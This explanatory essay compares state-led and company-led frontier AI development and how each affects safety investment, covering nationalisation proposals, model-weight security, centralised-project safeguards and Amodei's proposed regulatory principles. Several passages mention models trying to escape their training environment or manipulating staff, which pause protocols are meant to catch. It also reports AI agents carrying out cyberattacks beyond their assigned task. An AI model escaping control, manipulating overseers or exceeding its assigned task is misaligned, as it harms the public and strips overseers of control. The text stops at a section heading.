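# Government-led and industry-led development of advanced AI: how each changes the incentives for safety

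## What government-led and industry-led development mean

Advanced AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The organisations closest to it, the frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under industry-led development, companies like these own their systems and decide what to train and release, within whatever law applies. Under government-led development, a state owns the systems, directs the work or has the final say over training and release.

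The choice matters for safety because a powerful model can do serious harm, either when people misuse it or when it acts in ways its developers never intended, and preventing that harm takes resources. Safety investment is the time, money, computing power or speed that a developer gives up to make serious harm less likely. Much of it goes into alignment, the work of making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Supporters of state control tend to think that companies will invest too little in safety. Their opponents doubt that officials would invest more, and worry about what a government would do with a powerful model once it had one.

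Most real arrangements fit neither label cleanly, because "leading" bundles together several powers that different parties can hold.

### Five powers

Government-led and industry-led development differ in who owns the system, pays for it, decides what to train and release, sees what happens inside, and bears the cost of harm.

Owning an AI system mostly means owning its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a thief can gain the use of it while the legal owner stays the same. Legal ownership also brings less control than one might expect. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of nearly 10% in the chip maker Intel and became its largest shareholder, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. But the stake came without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake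 in OpenAI*). At U.S. Steel, the government took no equity but secured a "golden share" with a veto over plant closures and other important decisions.

A government can influence a company by being a major customer, without owning any of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) gives the example of American arms makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The government typically owns no shares in them, but it is their main buyer and posts employees at their plants to check production and quality. It can also require them to fill its orders first under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private production for national defence. AI companies have many other customers, so the government has less influence of this kind over them, but it has started buying from them. In May 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web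 Services and others reached agreements with the Pentagon on military technology projects, according to a Guardian report cited in Vedomosti's *CNBC* (2026).

The definitions above depend mostly on who has the power to decide on training and release, which is harder to establish. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the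 government was approving access "customer by customer" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). By July two people had told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the White House called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). OpenAI could formally have refused the request, but it is much less clear whether it could have done so in practice, given that the administration had already put an export-control order on Anthropic's newest models.

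Seeing inside a developer means knowing what it is training, what its unreleased models can do and what has gone wrong in testing. A veto is of little use without this knowledge, since officials can only block a model they know about. Proposals in Congress differ on who should gather this information. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

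If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first. Liability law can make the developer pay for part of the damage, and a government can compensate victims out of taxes. Otherwise the victims bear the loss themselves, and they often had no say in decisions about the AI.

### A scale of arrangements

The table orders the main arrangements by how much of these powers the state holds. The entries describe typical cases, and real ones vary.

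| Arrangement | Who owns | Who pays | Who decides | Who sees inside | Who bears the cost of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governed companies | Investors | Investors, customers | The company | The company and its invited guests | Victims, and the company where courts make it pay |
| Regulated companies | Investors | Investors, customers | The company, within binding rules | The company and inspectors | Victims, and the company under stricter liability |
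| Companies with the state as customer or shareholder | Investors, sometimes with a state minority stake | Investors, customers, taxpayers | The company, under pressure from a large buyer or shareholder | The company; the state as far as its contract or stake allows | Victims, the company, and taxpayers through the state's stake |
| Soft nationalisation | Investors | Investors, customers, taxpayers | Officials on the matters they care about, the company on the rest | The company and officials | Victims; company and state may dispute the rest |
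| Centralised national project | Usually the state | Mostly taxpayers | Officials | People with clearance | Victims, and taxpayers if the state compensates |
| Project shared by several states | Member states | Members' taxpayers | A joint council | Members' delegates | Victims, and members as their treaty provides |

By the definitions above, government leadership begins somewhere within soft nationalisation, the growth of state control over companies that stay privately owned. The exact point is a matter of judgement, as the GPT-5.6 episode suggests. Writers usually take the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as the model for a centralised national project. For a shared project, they usually use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the international satellite venture.

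The last column varies least across the arrangements. Under all of them, people outside the project would bear much of any harm, and a change of owner does not by itself compensate them.

### The number of projects is a separate question

A country can have one frontier project or several, and either kind can be public or private. Bostrom, for example, proposes keeping AGI development in corporations that sell shares to investors around the world, with either several such companies or a single lead company. In the single-company version, governments could subsidise the leader, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust enforcement so that it could buy them. The project would then be centralised but privately owned. A government could also fund two rival public laboratories.

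Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that merging several projects into one changes how much they compete, how concentrated power becomes and how hard it is to steal the model weights. The effect on competition is not certain, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation can make a race between several projects less intense.

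People often confuse the question of how many AI projects there are with the question of who owns them. The argument that a single project would have no domestic rival to beat is about number, so it applies just as well to a private monopoly. The argument that officials answer to voters is about ownership, and it holds whether there is one public laboratory or five.

### Why safety can be underprovided

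In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to release a model, and its engineers estimate a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss, probability times damage, is $100 million. Another round of testing would remove the risk and cost $20 million, including the cost of delay. The testing is worthwhile for society as a whole because it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

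The developer, however, bears only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and strangers bear the rest. Its own expected loss is therefore $10 million. Testing would cost it $20 million and save it only $10 million, so it skips the testing, and society ends up $80 million worse off in expectation.

Economists call the nine tenths of the loss that falls on strangers an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who decides. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, the accident would do damage *L*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of that loss. A developer that considers only its own interests takes the precaution when *s × d × L* is greater than *c*, but society benefits whenever *d × L* is greater than *c*. In the example, if removing the risk costs between $10 million and $100 million, society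 would benefit but the developer won't do it.

Several policies could close the gap. Stricter liability raises *s*, which must exceed 20% in this example before the developer chooses to test. A testing subsidy lowers *c*. A rule that holds rivals to the same delay also lowers *c*, because the developer then loses fewer customers by waiting. A regulator can also require the testing, regardless of the developer's own calculation.

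However, liability is weakest for the disasters that people worry about most, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. SAN put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion. If one of OpenAI's models caused a disaster costing $10 trillion, a court could take the entire company and still recover less than 9% of the damage.

Some neglect of safety comes from underestimating the risk, not from externalities. If the engineers had estimated the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100, the developer would have calculated a total expected loss of $10 million and skipped the testing even with full liability. A new owner would correct this mistake only by estimating the risk better.

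The same arithmetic applies to governments. Bostrom notes, while making a different point, that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its economic output. If the $100 million loss were spread over the world in proportion to population, about $4.2 million would fall on Americans, compared with $26 million if it were spread in proportion to output. A US government that counted only losses at home would skip the $20 million of testing if losses followed population, but pay for it if they followed output. A state counts far more of the harm to its own citizens than a company does, but it still leaves out harm to foreigners, and the officials who decide for it bear almost none of the loss themselves.

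### What pushes on companies and on officials

The obvious incentive for companies is profit, which can work for or against safety. Forethought observes that competition can push developers towards safer systems, to the extent that customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. This gives developers much more reason to prevent harm to customers than harm to other people. Bostrom suggests that AGI could also affect its developer's shareholders so deeply in non-financial ways that they would consider more than their returns. A public benefit corporation, which has a public mission in its charter, has more freedom to consider goals other than profit.

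Reputation can lead companies to publish safety research or look for faults in each other's models. Liability is a weaker incentive for now because nobody knows exactly what it covers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force has been assigned to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. The SAFE AI draft would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

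Staff can influence a frontier developer because they are hard to replace and can leave or talk to outsiders. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

However, if a company forgoes a harmful but profitable product, a competitor may supply it instead, as Bostrom says. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes in an essay that Ya Libnan quotes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules with fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. Both could be right, since a company may sincerely fear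 a race and also benefit from the rules that would end it.

National security is probably the strongest incentive for officials. It gives them a reason to hold back a model that could help attackers, but also a reason to hurry if a rival state is close behind. Forethought warns that a government that centralises development to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if it has a bigger lead.

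Elections give officials a reason to respond to public worry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in the November 2026 midterms. Democrats won both houses, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. However, the poll grouped AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been angry about a nearby data centre and have no view on alignment.

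Budgets and careers affect what officials can do. The US federal centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Staff there now have some reason to hesitate before reporting an unwelcome finding.

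Secrecy makes such pressure hard to detect. The centre has stopped publishing its research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not released it in September. There can be good security reasons for keeping test methods secret, but secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies. Companies also keep secrets, but they do not have the government's power to classify information.

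### Who leads in December 2026

In the United States, private companies lead development. They own the leading models and make most decisions about training, while officials influence releases through reviews and requests. Six companies have signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. China's frontier developers are also largely private, but they work under strong state direction. At DeepSeek, one of the best known, founder Liang Wenfeng has secured his control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined its funding round of nearly $16 billion, The Information's *Behind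 DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports. Beijing also restricts foreign travel by top AI staff at private firms and has begun to require some of their relatives to get approval before going abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). In 2025, Bostrom knew of no national government running its own frontier project, at least publicly.

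## The case for a single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. "The Project", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), is probably still the best-known argument for such a project. A congressional commission called for a similar effort that November, and by 2026 several left-wing writers wanted the state to take over the AI companies outright.

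Supporters of a national project have different goals. Aschenbrenner and the commission mainly want the United States to reach AGI before China does, while the left-wing writers want to take a powerful technology away from a few rich owners. Aschenbrenner is also motivated by safety, which the commission's proposal leaves out. A project built for one of these purposes could serve the others badly. A government in a hurry has less time for testing, and voters can't easily control a secret project.

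### Beating a rival state

Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. In his forecast, officials slowly realise this, then act suddenly, as they did in March 2020 over Covid. The leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

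He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also thinks the government should do this, and early. If officials step in only at the last minute, he expects spies to have already stolen the important secrets. He also finds it absurd to give a company's chief executive sole command of such a weapon, when democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military.

The project he describes needn't be state-owned. It could work like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or as a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. After the most dangerous period, companies would go back to building civilian products, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

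Aschenbrenner thinks start-ups would do worse than a government project, but he concedes a lot to sceptics. He says governments have poor incentives, that he would almost never recommend heavy state involvement in an industry, and that he isn't confident a government project would be competent. Sam Altman, who runs one of those start-ups, has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

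Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission's definition of AGI is more demanding than most. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, it covers systems that match or beat people in all cognitive domains and outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

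The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Despite its name, the proposal doesn't require a single organisation, and several companies could have used public money to race each other. Its stated goal is speed, and it includes no safety condition.

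### Taking AI away from its owners

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, starts his case for nationalization with the question of who sets the limits. Anthropic had drafted a bill that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) describes this as a company asking for permission to hurt up to 50 people at a time. That reading is harsh, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His underlying complaint, which doesn't depend on that reading, is that a private company was proposing how much danger the public should accept, while the public has no way to inspect the company. Ackerman says outsiders can't even tell whether the labs are building something lethal or exaggerating to attract investors.

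Some readers took his column for a bailout plan, so he wrote a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). In it, he says the owners should get nothing, calls the issue a matter of sovereignty, and names the Defense Production Act as the tool to use.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, suggests that the Act might let the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control who gets scarce supplies. This could deprive outside projects of computing power without formal nationalisation, but the paper adds that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The government also could not lawfully seize companies without payment, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when it takes private property. It would have to pay a very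 large sum for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Other writers on the left would wait to nationalize the companies until they get into trouble. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the industry built its models out of humanity's collective work, and that if taxpayers have to rescue it, they should own it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the failed companies into national laboratories under democratic control. They point out that the founders started OpenAI, and later Anthropic, because they distrusted corporate AI development, but that market incentives changed both companies anyway.

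There is disagreement within the left too. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a state-owned system, and argues for ownership that is democratic as well as public. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the Manhattan Project as the model because, as Aschenbrenner notes, Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about it. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AGI project, which would give elected politicians some control, though far less than Ackerman wants.

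### The safety argument

The argument that a single project would be safer has five steps:

1. With only one project in the country, no domestic rival can overtake it while it stops to test.
2. With no shareholders, nobody loses money when it delays a release.
3. With the whole country's computing power, it can do more safety work without falling behind.
4. Its lead over foreign rivals is then larger, and it can spend some of that lead on caution.
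5. With the state's security services protecting it, nobody steals the model and wipes out the lead.

Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab, and its engineers want three more months for testing. If the company waits, it ends up two months behind the American rival. If the two companies were one project, they could wait and still be six months ahead of the Chinese lab.

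Computing power works in a similar way. If three companies have 100 units each, a merged project has 300. It could put 150 into testing and alignment and still have 150 for training, 50% more than any one company had in total. In practice the gain would be smaller, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers, who would lose service if the project took those chips. Merging the companies also wouldn't prevent the project's leaders from putting all 300 units into training.

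Hastings-Woodhouse sees a related advantage in having one set of rules. AI companies publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would make them stop, but she expects competition to undermine them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it.

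Regulation could also impose a common threshold on several companies. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow once AI systems are improving AI research. He imagines a week in which the alignment tests on a new model are ambiguous and the engineers want to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks such a decision needs a chain of command used to emergencies. This is plausible for the emergency itself, but officials who believed the intelligence reports might well reject the delay.

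None of the proposals clearly delivers all five steps. Aschenbrenner's project would be unified, but it could leave shareholders in place, and the commission's contracts would go to several companies. Ackerman's proposal would remove the shareholders, but taking over several companies does not merge them. The full safety argument requires a unified, publicly owned project with leaders willing to give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

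### Keeping the model from being stolen

Theft of a model's weights matters for safety because the thief isn't bound by the developer's precautions. Aschenbrenner says that if another state copies the weights, everyone depends on how careful that state is. The developer also loses the lead it was planning to use for testing. He believes that security alone justifies a government project.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for measuring how well a developer protects its models from theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could plausibly stop. They range from a level that is enough to stop amateurs to SL-5, which has to withstand the most capable states when the theft is one of their top priorities. The report describes such an operation as having about 1,000 specialists working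 for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, plus the spy networks and legal powers of a state.

SL-5 requires much more than good cybersecurity. Researchers who work directly with the weights would do so on completely isolated networks. Special hardware would let people run a model without being able to copy it. The developer would also physically limit how fast data can leave the site. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to leave, which gives guards some time to notice.

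Much of this still needs to be built. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do next. The top ten items included a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights and confidential computing, which protects a model while a chip is running it. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of their recommendations.

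Companies have good commercial reasons to stop short of SL-5. If a model were stolen, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the company would still have its own copy to sell. Isolated networks and constant checks slow down research, so a company that adopts them falls behind rivals that don't. Customers can't easily tell whether a lab could resist a foreign intelligence agency, and are unlikely to pay extra for that protection. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially.

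Money would not be enough, however. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's conclusion that a developer may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that they normally keep secret. The state can also investigate job applicants far more deeply than an employer can, defend a data centre against physical attack, and threaten retaliation. A national policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI was the most important item in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues.

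Aschenbrenner wants stricter controls on staff, with extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified information, and less freedom to leave the job. The threat of espionage may already be severe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders have little way to check this, because successful spies leave little public evidence.

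All of this supports heavy state involvement in security, but much less of it supports a single project. A merged project would hold every company's best ideas in one place, so one theft would expose more, and foreign agencies could concentrate on one target. The state could protect several companies at once, as it already does with arms makers. Gekker and colleagues propose this kind of help, including classified warnings and staff vetting for several private labs.

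Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have a 20% chance per year of losing their model weights to a foreign state, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a thief may need only one. If the state protected all three and cut each company's risk to 5%, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Merging them under the same protection would lower it to 5% if spies put no more effort into the merged project than they had into each company, but they probably would put in more. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the protection, and merging might reduce the risk further or might increase it.

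### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development. She proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

The first is a system for getting bad news to the people in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The threshold for reporting would be well below the one for pausing. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

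Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for project staff who think their managers are taking too much risk. Many agencies have a channel that only passes complaints upwards, but this one would have to resolve the dispute, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US nuclear power plants. A three-person panel with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would hear the case. The employee would stay anonymous, could have a surrogate speak for them, and could appeal. The channel would matter more in a single project than in today's industry, because a worried researcher would have no other American frontier lab to move to.

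Under the pause protocols, her second feature, even the most junior engineer could order an immediate halt on seeing a model try to break out of its training environment. The engineer would call one designated person to carry out the halt. This person would have no contact with the model during the posting, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it.

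The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Because the data centre would have no outside connection, it could not be switched off remotely, and the order would go through the same designated person.

A saboteur could abuse these powers. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause and making the risk team review requests quickly, but that might be too slow if a model could escape within minutes. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour limits the damage.

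The project would also stop at planned checkpoints before and after the main training run, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for its next use. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would not continue. Nuclear regulators require this of reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

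The third feature is the board that judges these cases. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians with technical expertise, and suggests appointing them the way the US appoints members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board could forbid a training run. The AGI board would need a supermajority to approve risky steps such as using a new model internally or resuming after a pause. It would have authority over technical safety and leave strategy to others, although she admits that the two overlap.

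The remaining four features are simpler:

- An internal audit team would check whether people follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division would track Chinese progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup from inside the project. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat from China to justify going faster.
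- A verification project would develop ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace, so the controls may have to be in the chips.
- A plan for automated research would limit how much AI systems may speed up their own development. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

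The executive branch could set up much of this alone. Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly asks Congress to give the board its powers and to change whistleblower law. The other entries below are based on how US agencies usually work.

| Feature | What the executive could do alone | What would depend on Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reporting rules, emergency channel, dissent panel | Clear legal protection for staff and contractors who dissent |
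| Pause protocols | Thresholds and emergency halts | The board's power to keep a pause in force |
| Board oversight | An advisory board | Binding powers and Senate confirmation |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Both teams | A special inspector general with legal powers |
| Geopolitics division | An office in the Defense Department | Funding |
| Verification project | A programme at a national laboratory | Funding |
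| Automated research plan | The plan and its limits | The board's power to enforce them |

Existing whistleblower law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control may not be able to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal that would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

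Without an act of Congress, the board could only advise, and the pause protocols would depend on whoever runs the project. Even with an act, much would still depend on whether the President could dismiss board members as quickly as the government dismissed the director of the federal testing centre.

The safety features also conflict with the goal of beating China. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may not yet be possible to write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, and she accepts that this would delay AGI. The commission's programme, which exists to race China, would then have a strong reason to drop the rules.

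### Could the government find the staff?

A common objection is that the people who know how to build frontier models work for private companies and wouldn't work for the government. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, Laye (2025) notes that nearly all the leading research teams trace back to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He also describes a workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. The participants doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is so specialised and private companies are so far ahead.

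Laye concludes that a new Manhattan Project isn't feasible. That conclusion is too strong to draw from a workshop of eleven people, and it rests partly on the Trump administration's view in 2025 of the state's economic role, which can change. He proposes a partnership like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid vaccines, in which the government would set goals, coordinate computing power and provide security while companies did the research.

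The objection is strongest against a project staffed by ordinary civil servants and much weaker against Aschenbrenner's version, where researchers could stay on a contractor's payroll. Pay would hardly be an obstacle, since 300 researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, a tiny fraction of the trillions he expects Congress to spend. Working conditions are a bigger problem, because people who can choose their employer may not accept constant monitoring and limits on leaving, and some would refuse to work on a weapon. US security clearances also normally require citizenship, which many researchers at American labs don't have.

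Aschenbrenner also expects AI systems to do most of the research by then. If he is right, the project would need fewer people to build models but would still need people to judge whether the models were safe, and such people may be harder to find. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that being a good machine-learning researcher doesn't qualify someone for her board. Most of the 111 AI experts in one survey hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. People who know both AI and auditing are also rare. The project might already have drafted most of the companies' experts, so she suggests recruiting from the federal testing centre and small independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which test AI models and study how to control them.

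## The case for private development under binding public rules

A government that would struggle to recruit AI researchers can instead regulate the companies that employ them. Most countries handle aviation this way. In the United States, companies such as Boeing design and sell aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new design may carry passengers. Supporters of binding rules want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which companies build the models and the state sets and enforces limits.

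An agency that doesn't build AI also has less to lose from a bad test result, because the model it would have to delay belongs to someone else. Officials running a national project would have to delay their own model, perhaps under a President who had promised to beat China.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so the company supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had convinced him that the danger to cybersecurity was real, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe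 model, much as the FAA can with aircraft.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlines a law based on risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between capability and safety. Each of these would change a different incentive. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

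Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. These requirements would reduce the incentive to leave dangers unmeasured. A developer that never measures a danger has nothing embarrassing to publish and can later claim that it didn't know.

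In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

Government agencies or licensed private firms would do the testing, looking for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, the regulator could block the model's release, its training or its use inside the company. Requiring these tests of every company would also reduce what each one loses by being careful. In the earlier example, a round of testing cost $20 million and saved the developer only $10 million. Suppose $15 million of that cost came from losing customers to rivals during the delay. If every rival has to run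 the same tests, most of that loss disappears and the cost falls to about $5 million, so testing is worthwhile even for a company that cares only about profit. Foreign rivals outside the law could still take some of the customers.

The power over internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's position hardened partly because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. If a regulator could only block sales, a company could still build a dangerous model and use it internally to develop the next one, which might be its most valuable use.

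Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, somewhat like bank supervisors. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Evaluators make concealment riskier. If the fine for breaking a rule is $100 million and a company has a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $5 million. If evaluators raise that chance to 50%, the expected fine rises to $50 million. Evaluators would also make it easier for rivals to believe each other's promises.

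Six researchers from METR have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. However, Mowshowitz thinks companies have not delivered fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect. A law could set how much access evaluators get and stop a company from sending them away after a critical report.

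Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The wait also reduces the reward for being first. Without it, a company with the best model can immediately use that model to extend its lead, so a company that delays for safety risks falling further behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

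But a waiting period limits how often a company can take a step, not how big the step can be. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled the speed of research, research would be 16 times faster after four generations and 64 times faster after six. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI similarly complains that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A company could also get around the rule by dividing one big improvement into several modest ones, or by describing its capabilities research as safety work. Embedded evaluators might notice, which is one reason the principles work better together.

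The last principle would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. The principle changes the incentive to invest in safety more directly than the other four, because even a chief executive who cared only about growth would have to fund safety research, including alignment, to build a better model.

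Amodei would leave a qualified agency to set the thresholds. That is reasonable for an outline, but setting them is the hardest part. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development means in practice, and warns that politicians will use a flawed version if its supporters don't work out a better one first.

### OpenAI would rely on an agreement between labs

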